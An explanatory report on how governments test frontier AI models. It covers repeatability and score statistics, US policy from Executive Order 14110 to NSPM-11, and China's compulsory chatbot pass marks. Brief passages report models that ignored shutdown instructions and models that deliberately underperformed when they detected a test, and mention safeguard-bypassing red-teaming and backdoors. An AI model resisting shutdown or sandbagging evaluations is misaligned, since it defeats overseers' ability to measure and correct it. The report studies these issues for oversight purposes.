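# Government use of standardised and repeatable evaluations of frontier AI systems

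## What a government evaluation of an AI model is, and what makes it repeatable

A government evaluation of an AI model is a planned test of what the model can do or how it behaves, which a public body runs, buys, requests or requires. The result is recorded. Most of these tests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which in practice are large language models like those behind ChatGPT. Officials want to know, for example, whether a model could help an unskilled person break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop that person. Developers test for these things too, but they choose the tests themselves and have a financial interest in the results.

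Governments took up this work in 2023. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) at a summit that November. Its American counterpart is a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and took the name CAISSI in 2026. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), UK AISI described its work as a secondary check and, unlike a medicines regulator, declined to designate any system "safe" and left release decisions to the companies.

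A test result is of limited use to a minister or purchasing officer unless they can compare it with another, such as last year's score, a rival model's score, or a score for the same model from another country's laboratory. Governments have therefore tried to make the tests standard and repeatable.

### Kinds of test

There is no precise definition of a frontier AI system. Laws often use the amount of computing power used in training as the measure, because capability tends to rise with it, though AISI concedes that this measure is imperfect and could miss other risky systems. Some models clearly qualify. In 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking tasks, and both did far better than the trend across earlier models had suggested.

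The simplest evaluations are sets of questions. UK AISI gave 101 microbiology questions to a series of models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that anyone can compare models on it. One example is GPQA-Diamond, a collection of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) uses it and other benchmarks to compare 22 models.

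Question papers cover many topics in little depth, and UK AISI uses them partly to decide which areas its experts should examine. Those experts do red-teaming, which means they search freely for failures or harmful abilities instead of following a fixed list. In 2023 the institute and the company Faculty AI tried to get past models' safeguards in this way. Basic prompting worked immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

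Neither method measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help than without it. A would-be attacker without a model could still use a search engine, so a study might give two groups of novices the same laboratory-planning task, one group with a web browser and the other with a browser and a model, and then compare their plans. In some of UK AISI's early work on novices, cybersecurity experts at the firm Trail of Bits judged which steps of an attack a model would make easier, but the study had no unaided group for comparison. Other early work found that models and web search mostly gave users the same level of information. Models sometimes coached people through problems in a way that search could not, but they were wrong often enough that they might leave a novice worse off.

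The results of all these tests depend on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to get a model's best performance. A model usually scores higher when the tester gives it a command line to run its own code, or keeps the best of ten answers, than when the tester asks the question once. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. A careless tester can therefore underestimate a model's abilities and wrongly judge it harmless.

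### Repeatable, reproducible, standardised, valid

In measurement science, NIST's *TN 1297* (1994) defines repeatability as the closeness of agreement between successive measurements of the same thing, made within a short time with the same procedure, observer, instrument and place. Reproducibility is the closeness of agreement when conditions change, and a claim of reproducibility must specify which conditions changed. Both are matters of degree, so an AI test result is repeatable if the same team, using the same set-up on the same model, gets it again within a stated margin. It is reproducible if a different team, working from the written method, gets it within a stated margin.

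A standardised test has a written procedure that everyone being compared must follow. This makes the comparison fair, but results can still differ if the procedure leaves details open. For example, if it does not specify how long a model may work on a task, two laboratories can follow it faithfully and report quite different scores.

An evaluation can be repeatable without being valid. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), published by OIML, the international body for legal metrology, distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably between measurements, from systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging many measurements reduces random error but not systematic error. A kitchen scale that reads 200 grams too high will be wrong by the same amount each time. Its owner can detect the error with a reference weight, but evaluators have no equivalent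 reference for a model's ability to assist a cyberattack.

Evaluators also have to argue that a repeatable test is valid. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, asks them to establish construct validity (the test measures the concept it claims to measure) and external validity (results under test conditions carry over to the real world). A model could score 85% on every run of a multiple-choice virology test without this showing whether it would help a novice in a laboratory. The Network also warns that automatic marking encourages testers to measure what a machine can mark easily, which may not be what they set out to measure.

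One of UK AISI's tests was consistent but gave a misleading answer. For its narrower hacking tasks, AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The cap was the same for every model, so the test was standardised in that respect. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI raised the cap to 50 million. One recent model's "time horizon", the length of task in human working time at which it succeeds 80% of the time, rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Repeating the test under the old cap would have given close to 40 minutes each time. The cap also distorted comparisons, because newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones. Across models from the past year, the trend in ability was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. Caps do not always matter this much. On a healthcare benchmark, every model levelled off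 within its usual budget.

Secrecy makes government evaluations particularly hard for outsiders to reproduce, though there are good reasons for it. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results, and the International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private so that they do not leak into training data. An institute's team can still repeat its own secret test, but outsiders without the method have to trust the results the institute reports.

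### Why a second run gives a different answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so every run should produce the same output.

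In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that changing the batch size can change this order, so an answer may depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With software that removed the effect of batching, all 1,000 were identical. Only whoever runs the servers can make this fix, so a government that tests a model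 through its developer's commercial service cannot.

Estimates differ on how much a model's test scores change between nominally identical runs. *M-GATE* (2026) reports changes of a few percentage points, mostly in models that reason at length before answering, where a small early difference can grow as the reasoning continues. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports double-digit changes. The two papers draw partly on the same experiments, so the larger figure is probably the high end of the range.

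Setting the temperature to zero can also make a test's score steadier but wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) describes a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 100%. At the normal setting, its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always correctly answers the questions it was more likely than not to get right and always misses the rest, so its score rises to 75%. Miller, who works at Anthropic, advises testers not to change the temperature unless they want to study the model at the new setting.

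Testers' own choices add further variation, and prompt wording is the most familiar example. A prompt that suits one model may work poorly with another, so giving every model identical instructions can be unfair. The International Network advises testers to mark all answers by the same rules, but to decide whether prompts must match based on the purpose of the test. Results also depend on the tools a model can use and the number of attempts it gets. A model that solves a task one time in ten will solve it at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. When answers are open-ended, testers often use a second language model as the grader, which may be inconsistent or biased. The Network advises checking a sample of the grader's marks against human marks.

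The model itself can also change without notice. A provider may, for instance, start running it in a compressed form that answers less well, under the same name. Testers can protect themselves only by recording the exact version, provider, settings and code, and by keeping full logs. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the same group under its earlier name, concluded from a joint test that even small differences in method can have a large impact. Written guidance on these practices is recent. When NIST published its own draft, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

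### What a score of 70% is worth

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 70% of them right. Those 200 stand in for a much larger stock of similar questions, and a different 200 would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much. For questions with only right and wrong answers, Miller gives it as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the score gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly 64% to 76%. Intervals calculated in this way contain the model's true average over the whole stock about 95 times in 100.

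If two institutes each test the model with their own 200 questions from that stock, one might report 66% and the other 74%. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is 4.6 points. The interval for the 8-point gap then runs from about −1 to +17. Since it includes zero, the institutes have not shown a real difference.

If both institutes had used the same 200 questions, much of the uncertainty would have cancelled out, because a hard question tends to pull both scores down. If the two sets of marks correlate at 0.5, a value Miller uses for illustration, the interval shrinks to about 2 to 14 points, and the institutes should look for a difference in their set-ups. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. In one reading benchmark, where many questions concern the same passage, Miller found that accounting for the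 dependence between them tripled the standard error.

Repeated runs reduce only part of the uncertainty in a model's score. A model may answer the same question differently on different attempts, and asking each question several times and averaging the marks reduces the effect of that inconsistency. It does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions the tester happened to choose. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. With 200 questions, repeats could lower the standard error from 3.5 percentage points to 2.0 at best. Asking 600 different questions once each would achieve the same.

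NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all questions like them. Enough repeated runs will give a precise estimate of benchmark accuracy, but estimating generalised accuracy precisely requires more questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. Governments nearly always want to know generalised accuracy, because officials are not interested in the particular questions for their own sake.

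Large changes are still clear despite these doubts. On UK AISI's 101 microbiology questions, the interval around a score of 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, far above the 5% of two years before. However, adding more questions of the same kind stops helping once a model gets nearly all of them right. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of UK AISI's narrow hacking tasks, even under the 2.5-million-token cap, so the institute could put only a very loose upper limit on their ability and would need harder tasks to tighten it.

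### How governments get tests done

Before release, only the developer has the model, so a government needs a way to get it tested. It has four options. It can require testing by law, as China does with compulsory tests that have fixed pass marks. It can make a voluntary agreement in which a developer opens its model to government testers. CAISSI works this way, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs its evaluations towards "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It can make its safety terms a condition of public contracts, though a developer that doesn't need the contracts can refuse. Or it can attach conditions to funding, which can apply even to people who sell nothing to the government. For example, a research agency can require its grant-holders to buy made-to-order DNA only from suppliers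 that check orders for dangerous sequences.

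## 2023 to January 2025: the American order that asked for standardised evaluations

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

American policy on testing frontier models began in July 2023, when several leading AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first was to red-team every major new model, using their own staff and outside experts. The companies promised to examine whether a model could copy itself, control physical systems, find and exploit software flaws, or make biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, as well as social harms such as discrimination. They also promised to publish a report on their safety evaluations with each major release, leaving out any dangerous details.

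Most of the companies already did red-teaming internally. According to KTVZ's news report at the time, *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, the new element was that all of them agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

The testing commitment covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so existing models and later ones that only matched them were exempt. The companies promised to work on shared standards, but they did not agree which tests to run, how much access outsiders would get or who would check that the testing had happened. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS),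 a Washington think tank, said in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step was valuable but had to lead to binding rules.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 2(a) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), states that AI must be safe and secure, and that this requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". This statement of policy did not oblige anyone to run a test. Section 3 defines 33 terms, but not "repeatable" or "standardized". The closest defined term is "testbed", a facility for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". Biden left the agencies to work out what a repeatable, standardised evaluation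 would look like.

Most of that work fell to NIST under section 4.1. It had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for red-teaming and to start an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for measuring harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to help make testbeds available to developers. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, had the same 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools and testbeds. These had to cover nuclear, biological, chemical and energy-security threats at least, and to be capable of assessing models somewhat more advanced than those of the day. (Elsewhere, the order tied federal research money to the screening of DNA orders.)

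The compulsory part, Section 4.2, applied to companies developing, or planning to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so one that could help a novice make a chemical weapon qualified even if its developer had trained it to refuse.

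These companies had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected training from attack. They had to report who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model) and how they kept the weights secure. They also had to report red-team results and any steps they had taken to improve those results. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to disclose its location and computing power.

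The order envisaged two stages for reporting red-team results. Once NIST had issued its guidance, companies would report how their models performed in tests based on it. Until then, they had to report the results of "any" red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. A company that had not tested its model for help with biological weapons, for example, had nothing to disclose on that subject and broke no rule. Section 4.2 did not require any particular test, set a pass mark or allow officials to delay a release.

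The second stage was the order's main way of moving from reporting to standardised tests, but it depended on NIST finishing its guidance and making it specific enough to define the tests.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that surveys defence-related industries, was responsible for collecting the reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent rule. Companies would notify BIS every quarter of any large training run or cluster planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions, including questions about red-team results. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. The law firm Hinckley Allen warned that companies that failed to comply would risk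 civil and criminal penalties.

### What the compute thresholds caught and missed

Officials needed a way to identify, before any testing, which models developers had to report. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the order used the amount of computation in training. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

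A computing cluster at the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. Real clusters run below their maximum, so actual training would take longer.

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. BIS proposed to count each of these steps as two operations. Without that rule, one developer could report half as much computation as another for an identical training run.

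BIS wrote in September 2024 that the general threshold was higher than the training computation of "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Like the July 2023 commitments, the order's reporting duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

Critics objected that computation is a poor proxy for danger, and the government's own U.S. AI Safety Institute largely agreed. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) says that measures such as training compute have "limited precision and an uncertain relationship" to what a model can do and how people might misuse it, and that many smaller, specialised models can also be misused. The order's lower threshold addressed this only for biology, so the developer of a specialised chemistry model did not have to report anything until its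 training compute passed 10²⁶ operations.

The threshold also didn't account for improvements made after training. At the top of the range that UK AISI cites, better prompts and tools can improve a model as much as using twenty times more training compute would. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold, could then perform like one trained with twice the threshold. Better training methods also make a fixed threshold less effective, because they let later developers reach the same ability with less computation.

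Some of these objections had good answers. A developer can estimate a training run's computation in advance from the number of chips and the time it plans to use them, but can test a model only once it exists. The order also told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. Including a harmless model imposed little burden, since crossing the threshold led only to paperwork. BIS expected its rule to take the new respondents 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 of them. These answers justify including some large but harmless models, but they do little to address small dangerous ones, whose developers did not have to report.

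### The argument over the Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no new law for the purpose, so section 4.2 of Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed that act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards military needs. Critics argued that overseeing commercial software was a different purpose, and that a president who wanted to do it should ask Congress for the power.

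BIS made the government's case in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. The Act allows the president to demand information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, which it defines to include homeland security and help for critical infrastructure. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software were already using AI. BIS argued that the government therefore had to know who was building the most capable models, whether they were reliable enough for uses in which an error could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS said the government also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

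This argument is strongest for models that the armed forces might buy. It is weaker for a consumer chatbot's results in a test of self-replication, which BIS could connect to defence only through possible misuse by adversaries. However, BIS cited a power to obtain information, and the order used it only for that purpose. The passages BIS quoted concern reports, records, inspections and testimony, and do not mention requiring a company to run a new safety test.

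Others thought the reporting rule too weak. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wanted companies to disclose unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it. It also wanted the quarterly reports to describe each company's current safety and security practices.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

NIST published the first draft of its guidance, NIST AI 800-1, on 26 July 2024, the last day of its 270-day deadline. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, criticised the draft. It said the institute should acknowledge how limited the methods for measuring misuse risk still were, and should label recommended practices "aspirational" where no technical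 guidance existed. In the second draft, published on 15 January 2025, NIST listed such limitations and said that some objectives might be difficult to achieve fully with current science.

The voluntary guidance described seven objectives, from identifying risks before training to disclosing how the developer had managed them. A developer would first look at similar models already in use, then write down who might misuse the new one, what steps they would have to take and which of those steps the model could help with. The developer would also estimate the model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it added beyond that of tools attackers already had.

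For the next step, testing, the institute suggested starting with cheap automated tests and moving to more expensive ones if the first results were worrying or unclear. An appendix described the options, from multiple-choice questions to experiments in which novices carry out laboratory work with a model's help. To avoid making a real biological weapon, testers could use a harmless organism with similar properties. Evaluators were to get the best performance they could out of the model and, when interpreting the results, allow for the possibility that a real attacker might put in more effort.

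The draft also asked developers to describe each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it", including the prompts, the settings and any model used for marking. This would have made tests easier to reproduce but would not have standardised them. Developers could still have chosen different tasks or given their models different numbers of attempts, so their reports would have been hard to compare even if the draft had been finalised.

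### The October 2024 memorandum and TRAINS

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), also called NSM-25, divided the testing among agencies. It made the US AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for developers and told it to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release. The institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their new models. It now had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would assess whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether they could act maliciously on their own. The institute also had to recommend benchmarks for general abilities such as mathematics and coding, and report to the president every year on its findings and on whether its methods were good enough.

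Other agencies would do the classified work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects military networks, had 120 days to develop the ability to test rapidly and systematically how models could be used in cyberattacks. The Department of Energy had the same deadline to do this for nuclear and radiological risks, using automated tests that it would update regularly and a way for experts to question models directly. It then had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving the model. The evaluators would test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out hidden abilities.

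The government cannot publish the questions and answers needed to test thoroughly whether a model knows how to build a nuclear weapon, so there is good reason to keep such tests secret. Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information, so at least one other part of government could see them.

The Center for Excellence in Government Cybersecurity Risk Management and Resilience at George Mason University questioned whether voluntary participation would be enough. It was a fair question, since the memorandum's instruction to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation". The timing was also a problem, because the memorandum's earliest testing deadline was 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

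One part of the plan started sooner, on 20 November 2024, when the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it also chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, with the NSA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories taking part. They were to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, on subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. The institute had relationships with developers, and the other agencies had weapons scientists, secret information about threats and secure computers.

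### What ended with the order and what continued

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another order that month required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

The revocation ended the order's requirement that companies report red-team results. It also removed the presidential instruction behind BIS's proposed rule, though the Defense Production Act was unchanged and a later president could use it again. The plan to base companies' reports on NIST's guidance ended before NIST had finalised that guidance.

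The voluntary work outlasted the order. The July 2023 commitments had never depended on it. NIST was able to keep its second draft open for comment until 15 March 2025 because the draft also rested on an Act of Congress and the October memorandum. TRAINS continued after the institute became CAISI, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

The October memorandum also outlasted the order by more than 16 months. Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum kept the aim of standardised testing, at least for national security. It gave the defence secretary (acting through the director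 of the NSA) and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit "standardized" methods for testing and evaluating AI. On 2 June, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified testing of frontier models before release, again on a voluntary basis.

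## 2023 to 2026: China's compulsory tests with fixed pass marks

China had binding rules for public chatbots before Biden signed his order, and in 2024 it added a prescribed test with a pass mark, which the order lacked. The test mainly concerns the content of a chatbot's answers. Chinese officials have since written a good deal about more severe dangers, such as AI carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control, but they have not added these to the compulsory test.

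### How a public chatbot gets approval

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued with six other government bodies. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research and development, or tools that a company uses without offering them to the public, so a developer can train a powerful model and use it in-house without taking the test. Biden's reporting duty, by contrast, began when a company planned to train a model.

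Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. Public chatbots fall into this group. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so English translations of these rules vary.)

In February 2024, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out how to do the assessment in TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as the standard for the Article 17 assessment. Under the document, a company can assess itself or hire an outside agency. The company records whether it meets each requirement, attaches evidence and submits the report with its filing. If it assesses itself, its legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person responsible for legal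 compliance must all sign.

Missing a requirement does not automatically lead to rejection. The company can show that a different measure has the same effect, or explain how it plans to comply. In either case, the report concludes that the company "partially" meets the requirements, and the CAC decides what to do with the report.

### The questions and the pass marks

The company writes its own test questions. They must cover 31 risks, which TC260 sorts into five groups:

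- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of individual rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy
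- two failures of accuracy or usefulness, which matter mainly in specialised services such as medical advice

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of these. The company also uses two further sets of questions to test whether the model refuses the right ones. One set contains questions the model must refuse, which cover the first two groups of risks. The other contains questions it must not refuse, so a chatbot cannot pass by declining to discuss politics at all. These questions cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

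| Test | Minimum questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Training data must also meet pass marks. People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and find at least 96% acceptable. Software must check at least a tenth of the data and find at least 98% acceptable.

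### What changed in the 2025 standard

National standard GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), succeeded TC260-003 and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included state institutes, universities, and companies that have to meet it, such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so the duty to carry out an assessment still comes from the Measures.

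The numbers in the table all stayed the same, but their status changed. The 90% mark is in the main text of the new standard, while the refusal marks have moved to an appendix labelled "for reference". The question bank sizes, which were only recommendations in 2024, are also in that appendix.

The 2024 document required three checks of the model's answers, each on at least 1,000 questions: one by people, one by keyword search and one by a classifier (software trained to sort text into categories). The new standard combines the two automated checks into one. It also requires question banks to cover every language and type of content the service supports, and it tells companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

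Several provisions disappeared, including one that required companies to assess the security of their supply of chips, software and computing power. A second required companies building on another firm's foundation model to use one on file with the authorities. Under a third, on severe risks, companies were to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. TC260 had never attached a test to this third provision.

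Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published an English translation of the standard, doubts whether China can enforce the stricter provisions when its AI companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

### What a pass at 90% proves

Suppose that 89% of a model's answers would be acceptable across a very large stock of suitable questions, so that it should fail a test with a 90% pass mark. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, the expected number of acceptable answers is 890, and the standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 1,000), or about one percentage point (10 answers). The pass mark of 900 is about one standard error above the expected result, so the model would pass about 17% of the time.

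If the model is retested with a fresh sample each time, it has a 31% chance of passing at least once in two attempts and a 52% chance in four. The 2024 document sets no limit on attempts. Conversely, a model with a true rate of 91% wrongly fails about one time in eight.

Requiring several checks makes a pass by chance less likely if each check uses different questions. If people and software marked identically, the 89% model would pass both of the 2025 checks about 3% of the time, and all three of the 2024 checks about 0.5% of the time. If a company ran every check on the same 1,000 answers, the model's chance of passing them all would stay at 17%. A larger sample would be a simpler remedy. With 10,000 questions, the model would pass a single check less than 0.1% of the time.

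The refusal tests are less precise because the samples are smaller. A model that refuses 94% of the questions it should refuse has a more than one in four chance of reaching the 95% pass mark on a sample of 300.

An overall average can also hide a serious weakness. A bank of 2,000 questions has to include only 50 on terrorism and extremism, so about 25 would appear in a sample of 1,000. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test would probably miss the problem too, because its bank of 500 has to include only 20 such questions. A model that answered all 20 and refused everything else would still have a refusal rate of 96%.

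### What the test leaves out

The test measures what a model writes in response to ordinary questions, not whether it can break into a network or how much it would help a novice make a pathogen. Some dangerous answers would count as unacceptable, such as those that promoted terrorism or broke the law, but the tester does not have to give the model tools, set it a long task or try to get its best performance.

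The compulsory test does not measure hacking ability, an omission that matters more as Chinese models improve. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (August 2026) reported on GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai. The company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. American government testers, however, have measured hacking ability in other Chinese models.

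### What China has done about severe risks

TC260 has dealt with these risks mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that it has updated every year since 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control in version 2.0 (September 2025). That version added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new approach a "major leap".

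TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, calling for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks and warning that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can predict or control. It describes models that ignored shutdown instructions and others that deliberately did worse once they detected a test. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. The framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

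State-linked institutes have begun to design tests. The most prominent is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its AI Safety Benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. (Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has since joined TC260's working group on the subject.) The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. Its first results for 2026 were for AI agents that run on users' devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse to carry out malicious tasks. CAICT does not name the models in its published results, so readers cannot tell which did badly.

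Opinions differ among these institutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Regular public testing for severe risks has come from outside government. In 2025, Concordia AI launched a platform that tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Developers do not need a good result on it to launch a service.

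In April 2026, China also issued two sets of binding AI rules on other matters, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes. One regulates AI companions and bans virtual partners for minors. The other requires universities, research institutes and companies to have ethics committees review AI projects before they start, with a further expert review for certain high-risk projects. An ethics committee could ask for evidence about dangerous abilities, but it would be judging a project rather than giving a model a standard test. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that an earlier revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a passage on AI but created no new duties for developers.

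In July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke publicly of "loss of control" over AI, his first known use of the phrase specifically about AI. *Forum*, from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, cautions that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. In September the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including threats to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

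### The most standardised regime, or a test of censorship

China's system is arguably the most procedurally standardised in force. It applies the same minimum sample sizes and pass marks to every public chatbot, and it requires a new assessment after important updates. It also penalises models that refuse too often, whereas a test that counted only harmful answers would reward them.

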